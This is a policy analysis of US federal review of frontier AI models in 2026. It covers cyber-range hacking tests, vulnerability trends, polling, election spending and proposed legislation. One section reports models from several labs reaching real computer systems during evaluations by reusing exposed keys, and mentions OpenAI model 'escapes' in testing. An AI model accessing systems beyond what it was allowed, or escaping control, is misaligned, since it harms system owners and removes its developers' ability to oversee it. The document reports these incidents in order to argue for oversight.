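Britain's AI Security Institute tests AI models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. The model has to plan a whole attack, carry it out and recover from its mistakes without human help. In April, the institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a small company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

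Mowshowitz's *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* includes results for a later version of Mythos Preview and for GPT-5.5. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) has the newest results, published on 1 December.

| Range | Model | Successful runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
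| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of Britain's signals-intelligence agency, reviewed the design. Earlier ranges contained a weak route planted for models to find, but this one did not, so the models had to find their own way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 in computing costs. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429.

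The range took five months to build, and the institute had expected it to stay unsolved for much longer. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the model family whose launch officials restricted in June, failed every attempt. Less than six months later, its successors solved the range every time.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out the limits of the test. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was monitoring the network or responding to attacks. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the designers intended, as if they had already broken into part of the network. The network was smaller than most companies' networks. The results therefore don't show that a customer could use the public version of Astra to break into a real company. These limits are less likely to explain the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, because all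 three models were tested on the same network.

Another outside evaluator, Irregular, found a large jump. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on challenges that involve real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite", so future results could be even more alarming.

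The British test results also support OpenAI's "Critical" rating on the second of its two criteria. OpenAI says a model reaches that level if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish, given only a general goal.

The institute also estimates how fast hacking ability is growing, using the length of task, in a human expert's time, that models complete 80% of the time. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 it thought this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, the two rates multiply the length of task by

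$$2^{12/8} \approx 2.8 \quad\text{and}\quad 2^{12/4.7} \approx 5.9$$

New models have shown the danger repeatedly since April, and British officials have also measured it themselves and published their findings. American officials have a benchmark, but it is classified, and CAISI had stopped publishing its research by November. If worry in Washington begins to fade, British results are the most likely to revive it in public.

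### Have attacks increased?

Tests show what models can do, but politicians will eventually ask whether anyone has been hurt. Here the evidence is much less clear.

AI has helped people find more software flaws. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,222 CVEs, or entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker counted 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to people searching with AI, and says the share that attackers exploit has held steady at about 1.4%.

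That percentage sounds reassuring, but a steady share of a doubled total means that attackers are exploiting about twice as many flaws:

$$0.014 \times 48{,}150 \approx 670 \qquad 0.014 \times 100{,}222 \approx 1{,}400$$

Other measures of the increase differ. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* found that attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, almost the same as in 2024 and 2025. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Cisco's research unit, Talos, found that additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37% while published flaws rose 105%. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google found exploitation rose almost 100%. These studies cover different periods and define exploitation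 differently, but none found attacks rising faster than discoveries, the outcome that the warnings in April had led people to expect.

These counts exclude attacks that don't use a catalogued flaw. On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers combine automated hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. They look for old mistakes, such as a forgotten key, that an AI system can find in minutes. Attackers reportedly used one of these tools in a break-in at the European Commission in October. The NCSC said that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

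So the ability has already spread to some degree, and the American review has little effect on these attackers. The AI Security Institute found that open-weight models had narrowed the 6-to-10-month gap it measured in 2025, but cautioned that they might take longer to match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Even so, better open models are likely to be better at hacking too. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the AI Security Institute's view that hacking ability increasingly comes as a by-product of better programming and autonomy. A developer can't easily remove it without making the model worse at its ordinary work. Future models are therefore likely to keep renewing the alarm, whether or not their developers want them to hack.

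### Why the alarm might still fade

Talos expects the surge in discoveries to level off once AI has worked through old code. The numbers so far are consistent with a backlog. Microsoft averaged about 100 vulnerability advisories a month before June and issued 1,415 in October, but attackers had exploited only one of the October flaws when Microsoft published them. If the monthly total falls in 2027, officials may reasonably conclude that the worst is over.

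Defenders have gained a great deal from the same models. According to a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, Firefox's developers used Mythos to fix more security bugs in April than in the previous 15 months combined. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a British government case study, describes trials of frontier models in public-sector cyber defence. If companies come to see these models mainly as protection, they will resent a review that delays their release.

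Some of the feared harm may also have been overestimated. Mowshowitz notes that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt lowered his estimate of the damage Mythos would have done if Anthropic had simply released it. Defenders work much faster in an emergency than they normally do. Downs's issue-attention cycle would predict that the public gets bored at about this point, when banks are still open and patching is tedious and expensive.

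The argument from old code is weaker than it looks because companies keep writing new code, much of it with AI, and someone has to check that as well. Patches also can't fix every weakness, since people will go on losing keys and setting up networks badly. Dave Chismon, an NCSC official, thinks AI will help attackers more than defenders for now because autonomous defensive systems are not yet reliable (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). His warning came before the rise that the NCSC described in November, so at least one forecast of harm has begun to come true.

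### Three other alarms

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a version about a twelfth of that size. The company feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, spam and messages impersonating others. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two recent graduates had built and released a copy. Governments took no part in the decision, and the episode gave sceptics an example of a laboratory's warning that was followed by little harm.

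Alarm about AI-made election deception peaked in 2024. In January, phone calls imitating President Biden's voice urged New Hampshire voters not to vote in the state's primary. Within three weeks, federal regulators declared that existing limits on automated calls covered AI voices. About 20 states had laws on political deepfakes by the end of the year. But Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who study exaggerated claims about AI, examined 78 uses of AI in that year's elections and found no deceptive intent in half of them. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election misinformation its fact-checkers had rated. Public attention moved on, but most of the state laws remained. A federal judge struck down two of California's in August 2025.

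Concern about biological weapons has lasted longer, mostly inside companies. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4, including filters on prompts and answers to block help with such weapons. It could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them, though it had not established that it was. OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent that July. The Stimson Center notes that Anthropic still had safeguards for biology and chemistry on Fable 5 in June 2026. Nobody is publicly known to have carried out a biological attack with an AI model's help, but test results keep getting more worrying. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments.

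Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that biological defences, such as vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment and outbreak-detection systems, also take far longer to prepare than a software patch. A thirty-day review would give a software company useful time but do little for a vaccine maker.

| Condition | Hacking, 2026 | GPT-2, 2019 | Election deception, 2024 | Biological weapons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
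| New models show the danger again | Yes | Partly; better text, no clear harm | Partly; better fakes, little clear effect | Yes, in tests |
| Officials can measure it | Yes | No | No; effects on votes are hard to isolate | Partly; tests stop short of a weapon |
| A powerful institution bears the loss | Yes; banks | No | Yes; politicians | No single one |
| Remedy short of a ban | Yes; patches | Yes; staged release | Yes; labels and limits on calls | Partly; filters now, other defences slowly |
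| Spreads outside any review | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Duration of the alarm | Eight months so far | About nine months | Faded after 2024; laws remain | Years, mainly in companies |

The spread of a capability can't explain why some alarms last, because it was present or likely in all four cases. Whether a remedy was available explains little more. The clearest difference between hacking and both GPT-2 and election deception is official measurement. Measurement gives officials new results to react to even when no attack has happened, whereas nobody could say how many votes a fake recording had changed.

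The election case suggests that a powerful victim matters most at the beginning. Politicians could easily imagine an opponent faking their voices, and they passed laws within months. Those laws outlasted the alarm because repealing them would have taken more effort than leaving them alone. Banks helped get the federal government's attention in April 2026, but the result was an executive order, which is much easier to revoke than a state law.

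Biological weapons don't fit the five conditions well. No powerful institution stands to lose more from them than everyone else, and officials can measure only part of the danger, yet the concern has lasted for years. The most likely reason is the number of people such a weapon could kill, which suggests that severity should have been a sixth condition. Hacking would rank lower on severity because most cyberattacks cause financial losses and delays rather than deaths, although an attack on hospitals could kill patients.

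Four cases are also too few to test five conditions, and the scores are judgements. The conditions were bound to fit the hacking case, because they came mostly from arguments about Mythos. Above all, nobody yet knows how the hacking case ends. In October 2019, eight months after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI was still withholding the full model, so a table made then would have recorded that alarm as continuing too.

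### From hacking to loss of control

Some people hoped that Mythos would make officials worry about AI more generally, including the danger that developers could lose control of their own systems, but at first it did not. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that "the Mythos moment is really a cyber moment". Mowshowitz, who quotes the remark, complained that officials were treating the danger as a one-off. The June order reflected Michael's view.

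Incidents during the laboratories' tests that summer made the two dangers harder to separate. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real computer systems during security evaluations, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords and keys. The models needed some hacking ability to get in, but the developers had not meant them to attack those systems, and better patches would not have explained why they did.

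Official interest has since widened somewhat to include loss of control. The SI Force asked for a report on "model control and accountability" alongside cybersecurity and biosecurity, and the companies have promised to publish plans for technical controls. But Trump had called the laboratories' fears a hoax in September, officials do not yet test for loss of control before release, and there is no sign that the NSA's benchmark has changed.

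Concern about more than cyberattacks would give officials a reason to keep examining models even after companies had patched most of the flaws. A year with few cyberattacks would be little evidence of whether a model would obey its developers in unfamiliar conditions. If the next frightening incident involves a model acting against instructions, officials who had already thought about control would be less likely to improvise another directive like the one against Anthropic.

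But the widening is probably a disadvantage for the review as it stands. Some people who reject most other warnings about AI take hacking seriously. Leicht and Phillips-Robins note that David Sacks, who generally dismisses concerns about AI as hypothetical, conceded that the cyber risks of Mythos were "more on the real side". He would be unlikely to say the same about loss of control. Officials also have no agreed measure of loss-of-control risk comparable to the number of networks a model can break into, so companies could dispute a bad result more easily.

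A review of finished models can also come too late. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that some of the most serious future risks may come from models that companies use internally before any release. OpenAI's escapes in 2026 happened during testing and training, so such a review would not have prevented them. The early-warning system that Michael is building is better suited to this danger than the thirty-day review.

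## Who wants to keep, widen or end federal review?

Most Americans want more oversight of AI than Order 14409 provides, but it is much less clear that the issue affects how they vote. The companies and politicians who follow the issue closely disagree about whether the review should stay as it is or become compulsory.

### How many people agree, and how many vote on it

Quinnipiac University surveyed 1,202 American adults from 24 to 27 September 2026, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. These are the main results in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026):

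| Question, in short | Answers |
| --- | --- |
| How important is it for the United States to establish guardrails for AI? | Very, 74%; somewhat, 17%; not so or not at all, 7% |
| Should developers have to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows AI development? | Support, 86%; oppose, 9% |
| What should American AI companies do? | Stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, 30%; slow down, 47% |
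| Are you concerned that future AI could threaten human survival? | Very, 38%; somewhat, 35%; not so or not at all, 25% |
| Which concerns you more? | People using AI to do harm, 52%; autonomous AI agents doing harm, 33% |

Three in ten people chose stopping until the systems had been evaluated, which is close to a pause-and-review regime, even though they could have chosen a slowdown. Other pollsters found similar caution that month. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

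The 86% figure probably overstates support for the review that exists. Someone can want independent safety standards and still dislike a secret test run by an intelligence agency. The question also mentioned slower development but not China. In the same survey, 69% agreed that staying ahead of China was important, and Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) points out that nobody knows how respondents would rank that against safety. The AP-NORC poll suggests that safety may rank higher, since about eight in ten people rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

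Public opinion hardly moved while officials changed course. In March, before Mythos, 55% of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In September, after Mythos and the Hugging Face break-in, 53% did. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found a larger swing over a longer period. The share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Official policy moved in the same directions, though Gallup asked about harm, not regulation.

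Politicians can't tell from any of these figures how many people would change their vote. Suppose that out of every 100 voters, 86 support safety standards and 9 oppose them, but only 2 on each side would switch candidates over the issue. A candidate who backs the standards would gain 2 votes and lose 2.

In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone. After the election, Senator Bernie Sanders said that AI had become a major campaign issue nationwide. Both may be right, because much of the campaigning was about jobs and data centres. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 72% of people said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, up from 65% in March. Voters who care about AI safety also have no obvious party to support. AP-NORC found that 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21%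 the Republicans and 39% neither.

Leicht expected politicians to settle the question by looking at polls taken after the midterms. He told the podcast ChinaTalk in August that both parties were still avoiding the issue because they didn't know where public opinion was heading. He thought that once they had seen how much voters cared, they would go into 2027 convinced that they had to do something.

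### What the midterm money bought

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy in the 2026 elections. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with a candidate. Leading the Future opposes stricter regulation of AI companies and had raised more than $75 million by June, some of it from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to an NPR report carried by WYSU (2026). Public First supports regulation, and Anthropic gave $20 million to its affiliated nonprofit.

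Supporters of regulation had spent nearly $28 million by late June and their opponents $22 million, according to Fortune (2026). The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's Intercept analysis of campaign filings, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). They spent $21.3 million of that for or against Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written an AI safety bill and lost the Democratic primary for a seat in Congress.

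Chris Larsen, a crypto executive who backed Bores, thought Leading the Future wanted to make an example of Bores and warn other politicians that if they proposed clear guardrails, "we are going to crush you". Bores's defeat may have deterred them for a while, but Leading the Future then held back from hard races. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on the general election, and its network still had $34 million. Only 5% of all direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races.

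In November, most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost, including their biggest general-election bet, in South Carolina (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White 2026) reported that the side backed by the crypto and AI industries had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by 4 November. Together, the two industries had spent $74.7 million on losing campaigns and $28.3 million on winning ones.

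The results weakened the threat Larsen feared, since members of Congress now have less reason to think that opposing Leading the Future will lose them their seats. But Public First overstated the outcome when it called it "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Democrats won both chambers, so many Republicans would have lost regardless of their views on AI, and White's totals include cryptocurrency companies with other aims.

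Democrats will take control of the House and Senate in January 2027 and will chair the committees, which can hold hearings and issue subpoenas. Five Democratic senators asked the White House in August for its criteria for judging models and its grounds for restricting Anthropic's models. Democrats can use the committees to press for an answer and could also demand the unpublished framework, but Trump can veto any bills they pass.

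### Why companies began asking for rules

Sam Altman has taken several different positions on government approval. In May 2023 he suggested to a Senate subcommittee that a new agency license the most capable models and revoke the licences of companies that broke safety rules. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. In April 2026 he published principles under which OpenAI expected to pause development to work with governments on serious safety problems, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. By September he was endorsing Amodei's slowdown.

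Altman may have been responding to more capable models, or to whoever held power in Washington. The 2025 testimony fits the second explanation better, because models had improved a great deal since 2023 while the new administration had turned against regulation. Either way, his support for review in 2026 is weak evidence of what OpenAI will want under the next president.

The events of June gave other executives a more practical reason to want rules. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) relays a Politico report in which executives at frontier companies called the government's improvised interventions more damaging than anything Biden had proposed. One described the result as "a de facto European-style licensing regime". Paul Lekas, who handles public policy for a software trade association, said there was a real need for a formal process. An adviser to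 several laboratories said the labs feared that even asking the White House for clarity could lead it to retaliate with export controls.

The same report shows how arbitrary the process looked from outside. Commerce acted against Anthropic after Amazon's chief executive took security concerns to the Treasury Secretary. On 26 June officials let Anthropic share Mythos 5 with more than 100 approved companies, so those companies could regain access after 14 days instead of 18. Officials kept Fable 5 blocked without explaining why. Saif Khan, a former Commerce adviser under Biden, called the situation almost a complete moratorium on new releases. That proved too strong, because both developers' models were on general sale by mid-July.

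The laboratories wanted a predictable review because the alternative was an unpredictable one, whereas Coffee describes lobbying to weaken rules. Their support therefore depends on the government's willingness to intervene again. If several years pass without another directive, a company might come to prefer no review at all.

They also disagree about what the rules should be. Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, set out their positions in August:

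| Company | What it wanted | Likely effect on federal review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | One national safety standard, set by Congress, in place of differing state laws | Keep it and put it into law |
| Anthropic | Compulsory tests, independent evaluation and a government power to block dangerous models | Widen it |
| Google | An independent body, backed by industry and supervised by the government, to check voluntary audits | Move some of the work outside government |
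| Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia | No early restrictions on models themselves | Keep open-weight models exempt |

OpenAI and Anthropic differ most over state laws. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wants California, New York and Illinois to pass similar laws, which Congress would then adopt as the national rule. Anthropic opposes overriding state safety laws unless the federal replacement is at least as strong.

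Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia say that open models increase competition and help defenders, and that restricting them would leave the market to a few companies with closed models. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this, since more developers means more customers for its chips. Microsoft's interests are mixed, because it agreed in May to let CAISI test Microsoft's models before release.

None of these positions involves abolishing the review. The companies most likely to oppose it already have their exemption for open-weight models, and would probably fight only if officials tried to remove that exemption.

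### Do secret rules favour large companies?

In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) sets out their complaint that officials mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the August preview. The coalition argued that secrecy entrenches the largest laboratories because everyone else has to work without knowing what the framework says.

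The charge is correct about the secrecy, because a company that has read the framework can tell investors how long the review will take and design its safeguards to pass, while a start-up approaching the threshold can do neither. A month's delay also costs a company with one product more than it costs Google, which can keep selling its other products.

The review has so far been hardest on the largest developers. Anthropic and OpenAI were the companies that lost sales in June. Most small firms escape review because their models are too weak to reach the threshold or because they publish their weights. During the restrictions, customers who could not use Fable 5 had a reason to try an open-weight model. Publishing the procedure would remove most of the unfair advantage.

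Informal power also lets well-connected companies influence what happens to other companies. Amazon's part in the June directive is hard to interpret, because it is a large investor in Anthropic and also sells its own models. But a small company with the same worry about a competitor could not easily have reached the Treasury Secretary.

Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican congressman from Kentucky, doubts that legislation would be fairer. He complained that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and then fund the politicians who pass them, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Rules written this way might still last, because the companies would defend them.

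### Divisions inside both parties

Trump and many of the investors around him want AI development to continue at full speed, but a large part of his party does not. Senator Josh Hawley has campaigned to restrain AI companies. In spring 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved his bill to keep minors away from AI companions. Even Ted Cruz, the White House's main ally on AI legislation, voted for it, with some reservations. Florida Governor Ron DeSantis proposed an AI bill, but the Republican speaker of the state House blocked it. Transformer cites a Wall Street Journal report that the administration had tried to stop AI legislation in Florida and five other Republican states.

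Gallup found that the share of Republicans who trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 41% to 35% in a year. A Republican president after Trump could therefore keep or strengthen the review without going against the party's voters.

Democrats are divided mainly over whether to regulate frontier AI or stop it. After the midterms Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, called AI a national emergency and asked Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan has also called for a pause, and wants a joint congressional committee modelled on the one that oversaw atomic energy from 1946. Representative George Whitesides of California, who is starting an AI safety caucus with another Democrat and a Republican, rejects the choice between doing nothing and banning AI. Janet Mills, the Democratic governor of Maine, vetoed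 what would have been the first state moratorium on data centres.

Few people outside the Sanders wing support a pause. Amodei says he would accept one only if it were verifiable and global, including China, which he thinks is unlikely. Republicans attacked Sanders in the spring for inviting two Chinese scientists to speak by video at an event on AI's risks to humanity. The greater risk to the review is that Democrats who want a pause will refuse to support anything milder. They could also help the review, since a thirty-day test looks moderate compared with a ban.

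### Does public attention help?

Sanders's campaign divided people who worry about AI safety. Many of them had assumed that more public attention would get politicians interested and lead to better policy. Leicht argued in *Seductive Salience*, an April 2026 essay, that attention makes policy more volatile.

He argues that when a subject becomes popular, politicians attach it to the case they were already making. Sanders was already campaigning against large corporations and Hawley against large technology companies, so each used AI as a new example. Support for regulation then depends on how voters feel about the economy or Silicon Valley, which has little to do with what the models can do. A fall in unemployment could weaken support for testing models even if the models had become more dangerous.

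Leicht thinks some policies, such as large-scale redistribution to workers who lose their jobs to AI, could never pass without public attention. On frontier safety, though, he would rather have industry and the supporters of regulation agree on precise rules before the subject becomes a campaign issue, because he thinks a badly designed rule can be worse than none. A heavy-handed restriction on release, for example, might lead companies to use their strongest models only internally, where the public has less influence over them.

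One reply to Leicht is that companies will spend heavily to prevent regulation, so nothing will pass unless voters force it. Leicht calls this a rational reaction but thinks it fits the tobacco industry's opponents better than today's supporters of AI regulation, who have money and access. He advises companies to compromise early because a populist backlash would bring worse rules. Alexander McCoy, whom Transformer quotes, objects that Leicht's outlook "lacks sufficient faith in democracy" and in ordinary people's understanding of their own interests. Leicht admits that this objection worries him a great deal, but he answers that elected officials may try to find a solution first and let voters judge it at the next presidential election.

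The June order gives each side some support. Aides and executives revived it without a public campaign, much as Leicht recommends. But an agreement among so few people is also easy to undo, as the cancellation in May had shown. Leicht's bargain also relies on the threat of a backlash, which he wants to contain. Companies have a reason to compromise early only if they believe a backlash is coming, and someone has to convince them of it.

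He thinks public attention is much better for stopping things than for designing them, and gives the example of attempts in Congress to bar states from regulating AI. Opponents who agreed on little else, from Nashville musicians to listeners of Steve Bannon's *War Room*, defeated them. A similar coalition might defend the review if a president openly revoked it. Organising one would be harder if officials simply stopped asking companies for their models, because under secret rules the public might not notice.

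Attention can also shift to other AI issues. In Gallup's survey, 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade, and many politicians would find jobs, electricity bills or children's chatbots easier to discuss than the NSA's hacking benchmark. Transformer argues that if a child-safety bill introduced by Cruz and the Democrat Brian Schatz passed, members of Congress could tell voters they had acted on AI without addressing cybersecurity and other hard questions.

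## Can legislation make federal review harder to undo?

Officials could end the 2026 review simply by no longer asking companies for their models, so many of its supporters want Congress to write something like it into law. A statute would help, but it wouldn't guarantee that review continues. Some widely admired statutes have lost much of their effect within ten years, and some executive orders have lasted for decades.

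### What makes orders and laws last

In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017), the political scientist Sharece Thrower studied how long executive orders issued between 1937 and 2013 lasted before being revoked. Thrower found that an order's survival depended on the politics both when it was signed and afterward. Presidents were more likely to revoke orders signed by presidents whose ideology was far from their own.

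This fits Trump's revocation of Biden's order on AI, but it is less useful for predicting what will happen to Order 14409. A Democrat elected in 2028 would disagree with Trump on most subjects but might want more AI testing, and so might revoke the order only to replace it with something stricter. Counting revocations also misses orders that officials ignore but never revoke, which is a more likely end for a voluntary review.

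Eric Patashnik, another political scientist, asked a similar question about statutes in *Reforms at Risk* (2008). The Tax Reform Act of 1986 abolished many tax breaks in return for lower rates. Both parties had supported it, but Congress soon began adding breaks back. Few businesses had reorganised around the simpler tax code, and the committees that had granted the old breaks could still grant new ones.

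Airline deregulation, which Congress passed in 1978, lasted much better. Airlines rebuilt their routes around hub airports, an investment that made sense only if they could choose their own routes and fares. Congress also abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency that had controlled both, at the end of 1984. When passengers later complained about the results, no agency was in place to resume that control.

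Patashnik's account suggests two tests for any AI law, which are whether some group would lose heavily if the law ended and whether the law removes the means of reversing it. The second test is hard to apply to federal review because an official can undo it by doing nothing, and Congress can't abolish that ability the way it could abolish an agency that set air fares. The nearest equivalent is to let several bodies enforce the law, so that no single official can leave it unenforced.

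### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July 2026. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* called their 269-page discussion draft, published in June, the most serious AI safety bill so far.

The definitions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) cover general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A developer's duties increase with its size:

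| Developer | Size, over the past three years | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a covered model | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish a safety framework; pay for an independent audit every year |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier, with access to records at any time |

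The verifiers would be private organisations that had convinced the Commerce Department they were independent of the AI industry. They would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its risk of catastrophe, which the bill defines as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

Suppose a verifier values a model's benefits at $20 billion and sees a 2% chance that it will cause $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is

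$$0.02 \times \$500\ \text{billion} = \$10\ \text{billion}$$

and the model passes. If the verifier puts the chance at 5%, the expected damage is $25 billion and the model fails. Nobody can estimate such a probability precisely, so two competent verifiers could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

The bill would combine continuous auditing with a power to stop dangerous models. A verifier that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. Developers could release a model without waiting for the verifier, so the bill would not create a pause-and-review regime.

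The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes strict limits on this power. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding. Each order would have to include the reasons for it and what the company must do to end it. The company could request a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to the federal courts in Washington. Defying an order could cost a company $10 million a day, or $450 million over the 45 days of a provisional order. The largest laboratories could pay that, so the bill's criminal penalties for wilful violations may matter more.

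This procedure would give a company far more protection than Anthropic had under the June directive, but the company might have to wait longer. The directive kept two models off the market for 18 days. A provisional order followed by a final one could keep a model off the market for 135 days before the Secretary had to make a new finding.

The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a covered model because of an imminent catastrophe. That would rule out some improvised interventions, but officials could use export-control law again by giving a different reason, such as keeping a model away from foreign intelligence services.

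### Weak points in the bill

The bill's 10^26 compute threshold is probably its worst flaw. By Anthropic's account, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would fall below it. The bill would not let the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order against any of those models, however dangerous it was. Regulators could raise the threshold but not lower it, even though developers need less and less computing power to reach a given level of ability.

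The enforcing office is also fragile. Under the June draft, CAISI would have run the scheme on a budget of $100 million a year, about ten times what Congress approved for CAISI in January. The July bill gives the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill's only basis for the position is a single line in the definitions. The Commerce Secretary appoints the Under Secretary, so a Secretary who disliked the law could choose someone who would do very little.

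The bill partly guards against this by sharing enforcement with the states. Rep. Lori Trahan's office wrote in its *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), which covered the June draft, that the aim was to keep the federal government from being "a single point of failure". Under the July bill, state attorneys general could still seek penalties of up to $1 million a day from a company that published no framework or skipped its audit. Those duties would begin a year after the bill became law, whether or not federal officials had acted.

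The states could not take over every federal role, though. Only the Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order, and only the Under Secretary could license verifiers. If the Under Secretary licensed none, the very large developers would have no verifier to hire, and the strongest part of the law would stop working even if Congress never voted to repeal it.

The verifiers also do better on Patashnik's first test than any other part of the bill, because their income would depend on the law and they would have a strong reason to defend it. Accounting offers a rough precedent. After the Enron fraud, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required auditors to check listed companies' financial controls. Congress exempted small companies in 2010, but the requirement still applies to large ones, and the accounting firms paid to do the checks have a clear interest in keeping it.

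### Rival bills

On 19 November, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The outline proposes compulsory safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks and an emergency power to stop dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Its clearest difference from the FRONTIER Act is that states could set stricter rules.

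| | Order 14409 | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act outline, as announced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | High scorers on a classified hacking test | More than 10^26 training operations | Frontier models, with no size given |
| Who tests | Government, if the developer agrees | Licensed private verifiers | Outside checkers, not named |
| Who can block a model | Nobody, under the order itself | Commerce Secretary | Government, in an emergency |
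| Appeals | None | Hearing, then federal courts | "Due process", without details |
| State law | Unaffected | Largely overridden on frontier safety | States may go further |

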